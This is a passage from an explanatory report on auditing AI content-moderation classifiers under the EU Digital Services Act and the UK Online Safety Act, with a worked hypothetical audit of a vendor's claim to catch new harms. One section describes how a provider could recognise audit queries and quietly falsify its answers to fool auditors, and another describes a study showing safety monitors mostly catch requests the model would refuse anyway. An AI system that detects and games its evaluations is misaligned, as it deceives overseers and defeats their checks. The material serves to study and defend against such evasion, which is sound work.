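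The first DSA audits give reason to doubt that auditors will fault a platform's taxonomy for leaving out a category. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), a critique from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, covers most of the reports that nineteen providers published at the end of 2024. It criticises unjustified gaps in the audits, auditors' apparent reluctance to interpret the law, and their failure to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those from recommender systems. Auditors who are reluctant to interpret the law are unlikely to decide that a taxonomy should have included another category.

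However, the DSA Observatory found some of the disclosures useful, including the benchmarks that platforms had set for themselves. Outsiders can read a published benchmark and notice what it omits, even if the auditor accepted it.

The European Commission expected publishing audit reports to bring a "step-change" in transparency and to let the public compare providers. But comparison is difficult when each platform chooses its own benchmarks, because one that sets an easy target can get the same positive conclusion as one that sets a hard target. Providers must publish the report three months after the audit ends, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, allows them to prepare a version without confidential information, so some details of the tests may not become public.

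### How much an auditor tests

Before choosing its methods, the auditor has to estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. The recitals name three components. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform would break an obligation if it had no internal controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent or catch the problem. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own checks miss it, and has nothing to do with OOD detectors. Auditors commonly combine the three by multiplying them:

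$$\text{audit risk}=\text{inherent risk}\times\text{control risk}\times\text{detection risk}.$$

Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5% and puts inherent risk at 80%. If it puts control risk at 50%, detection risk can be at most 12.5%, so it has to test thoroughly. If it puts control risk at only 10% because it is impressed by the documents, detection risk can be as high as 62.5%, so it can test much less.

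This is a weakness when the problem is a missing category, because a platform's documents mostly describe controls for harms its staff already know about. They may justify rating control risk as low for hate speech but not cover a harm that nobody has noticed.

The European Commission has partly anticipated this. In its recitals, it tells auditors to consider how likely and how severe crises and "unexpected events" might be. Auditors should also use earlier audits, including those of similar platforms. If one auditor found that a platform failed to detect advertisements for money launderers, auditors of comparable platforms would have good reason to look for them.

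EU auditors can also get much more access than the researchers who tested commercial moderation services. They can request any information they need for the audit, including personal data and the training material given to outside moderators. The platform should let them inspect its algorithmic systems and test environments, and provide staff to operate and explain them. An auditor could therefore privately run new attack footage through a livestream classifier and read its scores, which would have been almost impossible for an outsider before the Christchurch attack.

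Having access doesn't mean that the auditor will use it this way. The recitals leave the choice of tests to the auditor, so an audit of a moderation classifier might involve any of the following:

- Reading policies and the company's test results. This may reveal that the taxonomy lacks a category, but not whether the classifier works.
- Checking internal controls, such as whether staff review error rates every month. EY's voluntary assessment of Meta's prevalence figures was largely of this kind.
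- Reviewing past moderation decisions. If the sample contains only flagged posts, it can't include anything the system missed.
- Submitting new items with known labels. This measures recall, but only for the categories and languages that the auditor includes.

A regulator or customer who reads a positive conclusion needs to know which of these the auditor did, because an auditor could do the first two very carefully without observing any of the classifier's decisions.

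### Error figures and access for researchers

Zornetta (2026), a law article on auditors' role in verifying what platforms disclose, describes the DSA as a framework with several layers of transparency. Besides audits, two of these layers could help reveal a blind spot.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. This matters because failures like Facebook's in Burmese, Amharic and Swahili in 2022 could easily go unnoticed in a global average. However, those languages aren't official in the EU, so this duty wouldn't have exposed those failures.

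An error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which errors it counts. If a platform automatically removes 10,000 posts and restores 300 after appeals, it could report an error rate of 3%. That rate would be the same whether the system had missed 50 harmful posts or 50,000. Even the true recall for a language can be high while the system misses every post in a small harm category.

The other layer gives researchers access to data. Under Article 40, a national regulator can approve researchers who want to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or how well platforms reduce them. The platform must then provide the data, though it can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness. A platform might well object to sharing its classifier's scores on these grounds.

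Researchers could use this right to request a random sample of unflagged posts and search it for unlisted harms. But they must show that the data are necessary and proportionate to their purpose. A search for a rare harm could require hundreds of thousands of posts, and researchers might struggle to justify a request that large when they can't yet say what harm they expect to find.

### What the UK regulator can require

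The UK scheme starts with a detection tool rather than a platform's overall compliance. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send a Technology Notice to a social media, messaging or search service. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) explains that a notice can require the service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content, with or without human moderators. For CSEA, a notice can instead require the service to make its best efforts to develop or obtain suitable technology.

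Ofcom must first decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A notice can cover only public content for terrorism, but it can also cover private messages for CSEA, which is why the power is controversial. Campaigners coordinated by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, told Ofcom that accredited scanning tools could weaken end-to-end encryption and create new security risks. Ofcom replied that it would consider such risks when deciding whether to issue a notice to a particular service, rather than when accrediting a tool.

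Ofcom couldn't use the power until the government set minimum standards of accuracy. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, Ofcom had issued no notices because the standards didn't exist. Ofcom published its advice and a draft on May 8. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on September 4.

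Once the standards are published, Ofcom also needs to set up an accreditation scheme, according to the *Technology accreditation feasibility study report*, which Ofcom commissioned from the consultancy PUBLIC. In May, Ofcom hadn't decided whether to accredit tools itself or appoint another body to do it.

### Grading the evidence

The May draft contains an audit-based assessment. The developer of a tool submits evidence on 16 objectives, which fall under four principles:

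| Principle | What the evidence covers | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Test results, quality of the data, reproducibility, comparison with expert judgement | 30% |
| Fairness | Bias, data processing, whether people can understand the tool's decisions | 30% |
| Robustness | Security, performance over time, recovery from failures, reliable operation, resistance to evasion | 30% |
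| Maintainability | Updates, quality checks, management of data, customer feedback | 10% |

For each objective, the developer answers a set of questions. An assessor gives 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and no points if the evidence is missing or seems misleading. The score for an objective is the percentage of available points earned. To pass, a tool needs at least 80% for the objective on performance metrics, 40% for every other objective, 60% for each principle and 60% overall.

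These scores grade evidence, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that the tool catches 80% of terrorism content. The draft is stricter about false positives than about missed harms. It sets no minimum recall, and the false positive rate is the only metric that every developer must report. This requirement fits the purpose of the law, since Ofcom explains that Parliament included accreditation partly to reduce the risk of tools wrongly identifying legal content.

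Ofcom has also published illustrative questions, one of which covers performance on unfamiliar data. To earn all 5 points, the developer of a machine learning tool must show consistent performance on a diverse out-of-distribution dataset and on unusual cases, formats, languages and cultural contexts. Regulators rarely ask for this so explicitly, and the question would give developers a good reason to run such tests.

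Under the five illustrative questions on performance metrics, a tool can pass the objective even if its performance drops significantly on out-of-distribution data. The questions are worth 25 points in total, and such a tool can still earn 1 point on the one about out-of-distribution data. With full marks on the other four, it gets 21 points, or a score of 84, and passes. If the developer provided no evidence on the out-of-distribution question, the tool would score exactly 80 and also pass. It would still have to pass everything else, and the final scheme may use different questions.

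The developer also chooses the unfamiliar data. Changes in format, language and cultural context are mostly examples of covariate shift. A developer could test a detector of terrorist propaganda on new languages and blurry videos, get good results, and never test it on content involving a different terrorism offence.

The assessor may also not know what data the tool was trained on. Some developers build tools without access to the underlying data, which is understandable when possessing child abuse images is a crime. If developers have a valid reason for lacking evidence on certain points, the assessor can leave those questions out of the score. This is fair to developers, but nobody can confirm that a test category was new to the tool without knowing what was in its training data.

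### Why Ofcom dropped independent tests

Ofcom's consultation *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024) had raised the possibility of a stronger check, in which independent performance testing would follow the audit-based assessment. Ofcom or another body would have tested tools of the same kind on the same data, with thresholds for metrics such as those Ofcom listed in an annex.

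In May 2026, Ofcom recommended only the audit-based assessment. It said it had left out independent testing partly because of the cost to itself and to developers, which might deter developers from applying. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom also had legal and technical concerns and rejected mandatory tests only "for now".

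The National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious crime in the UK, thought that testing every tool on the same real abuse images could build trust, but asked who could legally supply and store them. The mix of harmless and illegal items is also a problem. The NCA wanted an explicit ratio, and Ofcom noted that most of the content a tool encounters on a real service is harmless. A realistic mix would contain too few illegal items to measure recall for each offence, so it would be better to measure false alarms on realistic data and recall on a separate set.

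Ofcom also said it hadn't required developers to test their tools on a standard dataset themselves because it would have no straightforward way of knowing whether they had done so honestly, or had processed the data or results to make the tool look more accurate. This is a good objection, but it also applies to the test results that developers submit under the audit-based assessment. An independent test would largely avoid it. Ofcom's illustrative questions reward independent verification, so some developers may pay for it anyway.

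An unnamed stakeholder who responded to the consultation warned that a classifier built to detect sexual extortion may label requests for child abuse images as "benign". Because both are CSEA content, the classifier could still score very well overall on a test with many extortion messages. The stakeholder asked for test data that represented the full range of harm. Ofcom's draft requires data "representative of the harm being detected", but doesn't require developers to include particular offences or use a named dataset.

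Companies and public bodies also disagreed about where to test. X wanted continuous evaluation on its own platform rather than on imaginary services. The NCA thought that Ofcom might need to assess a company's whole process, since several tools can affect the result. Ofcom answered that when it accredits a tool, it won't know which service will use it, but that it may arrange independent compatibility testing before issuing a notice. Such testing would be the best opportunity in the UK procedure to look for a blind spot in realistic conditions, but Ofcom has promised only to consider whether the testing is appropriate.

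Two child protection charities, the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, wanted accreditation to become a recognised industry certificate. Ofcom rejected this and stressed that accreditation is not approval or endorsement. This warning matters to customers because vendors will have a strong incentive to advertise their accreditation.

### Would either procedure reveal a missing category?

The answer depends on why the system misses the category:

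| Reason for the gap | EU audit | UK accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never claimed to detect a known category | The auditor may notice by comparing the taxonomy with the platform's legal duties | The application form should reveal it, if the category is a terrorism or CSEA offence |
| The developer claims to detect the category, but the tool does it badly | Revealed if the auditor tests that category | Revealed if the developer tests that category and submits the results |
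| Nobody has named the harm yet | Revealed only if the auditor searches unflagged content | Very unlikely to be revealed |

The UK procedure is better at revealing the first kind of gap. In its draft application form, Ofcom asks developers which offences a tool can detect, which languages it supports and whether they intend it for livestreaming. An assessor can compare the answers with the offences listed in the Online Safety Act. For example, a tool may detect terrorist flags and propaganda but not fundraising for terrorism, which is a separate offence and might read like an ordinary charity appeal. Platforms' own taxonomies don't give EU auditors such a convenient checklist.

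This advantage covers only a small part of moderation. An advertisement recruiting money launderers would normally fall outside the UK scheme, because it involves neither terrorism nor child abuse. The EU audit covers a much wider range of illegal content, so an auditor could examine money-laundering recruitment even if the platform had never thought of it.

The EU auditor is better equipped to test for the second kind of gap because it can run its own examples in the platform's test environment, whereas a UK assessor mainly reads what the developer has submitted. The two regimes may overlap somewhat in practice, since Google asked Ofcom to align its requirements with the accuracy figures that platforms already report under the DSA, and Ofcom agreed that these could serve as evidence. A figure that hides a weak category in an EU transparency report could then hide it in a UK application too.

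Both procedures, as auditors are likely to carry them out, would probably miss the third kind. An EU auditor has the legal access to search a random sample of unflagged posts for unlisted harms, but it would have to choose to do so and persuade the platform, which pays for the audit, that the audit needs to include a search for harms nobody has named.

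## A worked audit of a claim to catch new kinds of harm

A customer worried about harms that nobody has named can't rely on these legal procedures and has to commission its own test. Suppose a vendor sells text moderation to websites and advertises that its service "catches new kinds of harm as they emerge". A classified ads website wants to rely on this promise and hires an independent auditor to check it.

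### A claim that can turn out to be false

The promise is too vague to test, because a single lucky catch would satisfy it. The auditor and the vendor could agree on a stricter version, in which the service flags more than half of the items in any harm category absent from both the training data and the taxonomy, while flagging about 1% of the website's harmless posts.

They also have to agree on who must prove what. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only on strong evidence against it. Suppose the auditor tests 100 items from a new category and accepts a 5% risk of error. To pass, the service must flag at least 59 items if the vendor has to prove its claim, but only 42 if the auditor has to disprove it. If the service flagged 45, the vendor would therefore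 lose its certificate in the first case, but its claim would not be disproved in the second.

A vendor that advertises an unusual ability should have to prove it. Cen and Alur point out that a company has little reason to supply evidence when the auditor presumes that it complies. With only ten items, an auditor who presumed compliance could reject the claim only if the service flagged none or one, so the service could miss eight of the ten and keep its claim.

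The auditor writes down the categories, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends this kind of pre-registration because it stops people from adjusting the criteria to suit the results. In this audit, it would also stop the vendor from arguing afterwards that a category its system did badly on was never part of the test.

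### One version and one threshold

The vendor gives the auditor a version number for everything that affects a verdict, including the model, the taxonomy and any lists of banned words, and agrees not to change any of it during the test. The auditor can check this by sending the same 200 items on the first and last days and comparing the scores. Some of the vendors whose services Hartmann and colleagues tested didn't disclose a version number.

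The auditor should set the threshold using the website's own harmless posts, not the test items. The auditor takes 10,000 of these posts and finds the score that 1% of them exceed. Because of sampling error, the true false positive rate could be from about 0.8% to 1.2%. The threshold then stays fixed for every category. If the vendor could lower the threshold after seeing which harms the service had missed, the vendor could pass any test of recall.

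### Where the categories come from

To find categories that the vendor's taxonomy omits, the auditor asks lawyers to list relevant crimes and, separately, asks the website's moderators to list the harms that users complain about. Suppose that the lawyers name 30 categories and the moderators 24, with 18 in common. Together they have named 36. If the two lists are independent, the total number of categories is roughly

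$$\frac{30\times 24}{18}=40,$$

so about four are probably missing from both. This is the method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. It gives too low a total when both groups think of the same obvious harms, as they probably would here.

The auditor then adds four categories that appear only in the vendor's taxonomy, bringing the total to 40. A search of randomly sampled live posts could add harms that appear on none of the lists. The vendor's taxonomy includes all of the 40 categories except recruitment of money launderers and trade in stolen medical records.

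### Unpublished items with harmless partners

For each category, the auditor commissions 100 harmful items and 100 matched harmless controls, or 8,000 items in all. The writers work from different sources and don't copy public datasets. For every advertisement that recruits money launderers, someone writes an honest one for a similar job, with the same length, tone and layout, so that the service can't pass by flagging every advertisement of that type.

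Specialists then label the items without knowing what the writers intended. If they can't tell a fraudulent advertisement from the legitimate one paired with it, the text may not contain enough information for any classifier to do so. The auditor should leave such pairs out of the recall figure and report how many there were, because the website will need another defence against these fraudulent advertisements, such as checks on who is paying for them.

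Sending the items to the service shows them to the vendor, which could train its next version on them. Brundage and colleagues say companies should promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting recognisable data in the test set, so an auditor can later check whether a model was trained on it. A simpler precaution is to keep some items back for future tests.

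### How an average hides two missing categories

Suppose that the service catches 95% of the harmful items in each of the 38 categories in its taxonomy and none in the other two. With equal numbers of items in each category, overall recall is

$$\frac{38\times 95\%+2\times 0\%}{40}=90.25\%.$$

The vendor could truthfully advertise 90% recall. On the live website, overall recall might be higher, because the two missed harms may be much rarer than spam or insults. The auditor therefore has to report recall separately for each category.

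A hundred items are enough to detect a complete failure. If true recall were 3%, the service would have a $0.97^{100}$ chance, or just under 5%, of flagging none of them. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that recall in each of the two categories is below about 3%.

Smaller weaknesses are harder to judge because, with forty categories, some are likely to appear by chance. If no gap exists, forty separate tests at a 5% error rate still produce two false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is 87%. Cen and Alur list multiple testing among the open difficulties of AI audits.

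Suppose the vendor also promises 90% recall in every category on its list. A category with exactly 90% recall would have 16 or more misses in 100 items about 4% of the time, so 16 misses is a reasonable warning sign. The auditor could require 21 misses instead, to keep the chance of any false alarm across all forty categories below 5%. But a category whose true recall is only 80% would reach 16 misses 87% of the time and 21 misses only 44% of the time.

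A better solution is to retest each category with at least 16 misses on 100 new items, and report a weakness only if the service misses at least 16 of those too. This requires a few hundred extra items. If forty categories all have exactly 90% recall, the procedure produces about 0.06 false alarms on average, and it still detects a category with 80% recall about 76% of the time.

### Removing categories from the training data

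The results so far describe the current product, but for most categories they say little about new harms, because the vendor trained the service on those categories. The auditor therefore needs held-out category tests. Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on restricted data for this purpose. Here, the vendor's engineers retrain copies of the service while the auditor watches:

1. The auditor chooses eight of the 38 listed categories by lot. Yang, Yu and Desell also split their image classes at random, and doing so here stops the vendor from offering only the easy ones.
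2. The engineers remove each chosen category from the training data, the taxonomy and any lists of banned words. The auditor searches the remaining data for examples filed under other names.
3. They retrain four copies, each without two of the categories, and a fifth copy with everything left in.
4. The auditor sets each copy's threshold on the same 10,000 harmless posts, then tests it on the harmful items and controls from the missing categories.

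The fifth copy is necessary because the same data and method can produce noticeably different models. If it catches far less fraud than the real product, the retraining has gone wrong, and the auditor can't attribute the other four copies' low scores to missing data. The auditor should also check for harms similar to the one removed. Training data without investment fraud may still contain thousands of examples of lottery fraud, so the auditor should either remove both or report that lottery fraud remained.

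Suppose the copies flag at least 59 of 100 items in five of the eight missing categories. If these eight categories were a random sample of new harms, the true share the service could catch might be as low as 29% at 95% confidence, so the auditor couldn't claim that it catches five-eighths of all new harms. Even if all eight categories had passed, the auditor could claim only that the share was at least 69%. Writing 1,000 items per category instead of 100 would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from having only eight categories. To support a claim of 90%, the auditor would need to test 29 categories and have all of them pass.

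Harms from a list also aren't a random sample of what criminals will invent next, and the language model underneath the service may have been trained on text about them before its safety training. An auditor can avoid both problems by storing a frozen copy of the service and testing it a year later on harms that first appeared in the meantime, which the copy can't have been trained on. The result would come too late for the website's first decision, but it would be the most direct evidence.

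### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and that black-box access doesn't let the auditor study parts of the system separately. In the imaginary audit, a flag could come from the model or from a list of banned words. The difference matters because a word list won't catch a new harm that uses ordinary vocabulary.

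They distinguish this from white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internals and the ability to train it further, and from what they call outside-the-box access, which includes training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For the moderation service, the practical differences are:

| The auditor receives | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still can't establish |
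|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Measure recall and false positives in each category at the vendor's threshold | Whether a category was new to the service |
| Verdicts and scores | Set a threshold and calculate AUROC | Whether a category was new to the service |
| Training-data records | Check whether a category or a test item was in the training data | How the service behaves |
| Supervised retraining | Measure recall on categories removed on purpose | How the service will handle harms unlike any on the list |

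Later in 2024, Cen and Alur recommended black-box access as the minimum, without disputing that auditors sometimes need more. They chose it because only the finished model shows how the system behaves. Training data can suggest a problem, but the same data can produce many different models.

Only queries can show that the service flagged none of the 100 advertisements recruiting money launderers. But if the auditor never sees the training records, the vendor can say that it already knew about this harm and detected it badly, which would not break its promise about new harms. If the records show that the category was absent from training, the deployed service has failed a held-out category test without any retraining. The records are therefore the most useful addition to queries for an auditor with little money.

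Retraining requires more cooperation, but the vendor doesn't have to hand over its model. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders run procedures on a model without copying it, and secure rooms on the developer's premises. Vendors may still refuse. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), companies are becoming more restrictive about their data and models as competition grows, which makes black-box methods more attractive to auditors.

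An audit report should list exactly what the auditor received, because access labels such as "white-box" don't have fixed meanings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, while Cen and Alur say that white-box access typically excludes it.

### When the vendor recognises the audit

Black-box results match how an AI system behaves in practice only if the vendor gives the auditor the same service as everyone else. Cen and Alur write that this match is guaranteed, but a vendor could recognise the auditor's account and quietly send its items to human reviewers or a more expensive model.

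Something similar has reportedly happened to regulators. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its Ad Library, a public search tool. Meta then reportedly ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. The regulators would have seen fewer scams even if Meta had done little about those the searches missed.

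A vendor may need to change very few answers to alter an audit's result. Godinot and colleagues study fairness audits that compare a model's approval rates for two groups. They show that with 400 queries split equally between the groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a difference of one percentage point. Similarly, the vendor in the moderation audit could raise overall recall from 90.25% to 91% by changing 30 of its answers on the 4,000 harmful items. Raising recall to 90% in both missing categories would take 180 changes, which is another reason to report categories separately.

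More queries to the same account won't reveal the deception. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies on a single audit interface can't detect false answers that meet the required standard, because they look exactly like those of an honest system. The auditor needs a second source that the vendor can't influence.

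The website's ordinary account can serve as that source. The auditor sends some of the harmful items through it, mixed with normal posts, and compares the verdicts with those from the audit account. If the vendor has altered $m$ of $n$ answers and the auditor checks $k$ of them, Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching at least one altered answer as

$$1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k},$$

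where $q$ is the chance that the vendor fails to recognise a check item as such. With 180 altered answers out of 4,000, 50 check items and $q=1$, the probability is 90%. If the vendor spots half of the check items, it falls to 68%.

Honest services may also give slightly inconsistent answers, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set a threshold on the number of disagreements. Suppose 1% of verdicts change when the auditor resubmits an item. Among 200 repeated items, an honest vendor would produce about two disagreements, with less than a 2% chance of producing six or more. A vendor that had altered 180 of the 4,000 answers would produce about eleven. The auditor should estimate the normal rate of inconsistency from its own measurements, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform can escape detection if it supplies that rate itself.

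In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the worst case is an audit in which the platform receives every query at once, because it can then work out the best set of false answers before sending any. Spreading the items over several weeks makes this harder.

Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger defence, in which the vendor has to label a much larger set of items without knowing which ones count. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval lets the auditor look up the answers it needs without revealing which ones they are. They prove that a dishonest vendor then has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. In the moderation audit, the auditor might hide the 8,000 items that matter in a set of 80,000 that the vendor has to label. If the vendor secretly used human reviewers at thirty seconds per item, their work would grow from about 67 hours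 to 667.

Using an ordinary account for tests may break the vendor's terms of service, so the contract should permit it in advance. The test advertisements go only to the moderation service, so the public never sees them.

### Recall where a miss matters most

The website also has a chatbot that helps users write advertisements, and the vendor's service screens requests to it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that safety monitors catch a smaller share of the harmful requests that the protected model would answer than of those it would refuse. If the chatbot would have refused a request anyway, flagging it adds little protection.

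The auditor can measure this by sending each harmful request to the chatbot several times in a private test environment, with the vendor's service switched off. Karne sends each request eight times and counts it as answered if the model complies at least once. The auditor then calculates recall on only the answered requests.

Suppose the chatbot refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers 100. If the service flags 855 of the refused requests and 40 of the answered ones, its overall recall is 89.5%, but its recall on the requests that could lead to a harmful answer is only 40%. The other 60 would get through both defences. Some categories will have only a few answered requests, so the auditor should combine categories for this measure and publish the counts.

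The figure applies only to one combination of service and chatbot. A website that changes its chatbot needs a new measurement, even if the vendor has changed nothing. For ordinary advertisements, the closest equivalent is recall on harmful posts that the website's other checks would let through.

### After an update

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. They want certificates to list the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For the moderation service, a new model, taxonomy or threshold would each require a new test.

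The re-test can be smaller than the original audit. Twenty unused items per category are enough to notice a collapse in recall, since a category with 95% recall should produce about 19 flags. The auditor can also resend a fixed set of items every day and look for sudden changes in the scores, which would reveal an unannounced update. But frequent testing produces more false alarms. Testing forty categories every month means 480 tests a year, and a 5% error rate would produce about 24 false alarms even if the service never changed. The auditor should therefore repeat any suspicious test with new items before anyone withdraws a certificate.

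### Who pays and how much

Most methods for catching a dishonest vendor assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that colludes with the auditor. It notes that a cryptographic proof can show that a calculation was correct, but not that the auditor entered the model's real answers.

Brundage and colleagues don't think a ban like the EU's on fees that depend on the result is enough, because an auditor may still hope that a favourable report will bring more work. They recommend that audit firms avoid depending on any one client for a large share of their income. Other industries often cap this share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, though Brundage and colleagues doubt such a low limit would be practical for auditors of leading AI companies.

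In the imaginary audit, the website chooses and pays the auditor, which removes the vendor's most obvious influence. But the website's managers may prefer a reassuring report if they have already signed a contract, or an unfavorable one if they are still negotiating, since it could get them a discount. A second laboratory could repeat the tests for five categories chosen at random.

Most of the cost is labour. If each item takes ten minutes to write and three specialists each take a minute to label it, the 8,000 items require about 1,730 hours of work, or roughly $70,000 at $40 an hour. Sending every item to the service once would cost $3.20 at the price Hartmann and colleagues list for Microsoft's service. Retraining five copies could cost much more, depending on the size of the model.

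Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that their most limited kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. Those figures apply to companies building the most advanced AI systems, so an audit of one moderation service should be cheaper, but a small website could still find it too expensive. With 30 harmful items and 30 controls per category, the writing and labelling would cost about $21,000. A test of that size would still expose the two missing categories, but not a category whose recall had fallen to 80%. Several customers of the same vendor could also share the cost of a full audit if they use the same version and each checks the threshold on its own posts.

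### Two certificates

Suppose that the audit ends with the results already described, and that the training records confirm that the two missed categories were new to the service. The vendor's claim has failed. It applied to any missing category, and the service flagged nothing in either of those two. The retrained copies do show some ability to recognise harms they weren't trained on, and the vendor deserves credit for that. A certificate could fairly read:

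> Over six weeks, the auditor tested version 4.2 of the service on unpublished English text, at a threshold that flags about 1% of the website's harmless posts. In each of 38 harm categories, the service flagged at least 85 of 100 harmful items. It flagged none of 100 advertisements recruiting money launderers and none of 100 selling stolen medical records. Under the auditor's supervision, the vendor retrained copies of the service without eight of the 38 categories. The copies flagged at least 59 of 100 items in five of those eight. The service flagged 40 of the 100 harmful requests that the website's chatbot would have answered. The auditor did not test images or other languages. These results do not establish how the service will perform on harms outside the categories tested. This certificate lapses if the vendor changes the service or the website changes the threshold. The chatbot result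 also lapses if the website changes its chatbot.

The vendor's marketing department would probably prefer something shorter. It might take the 90.25% average, which comes almost entirely from categories that the service had trained on, and apply it to new ones. The evidence would not justify this certificate:

> Independently proven to catch 90% of new and emerging harms.
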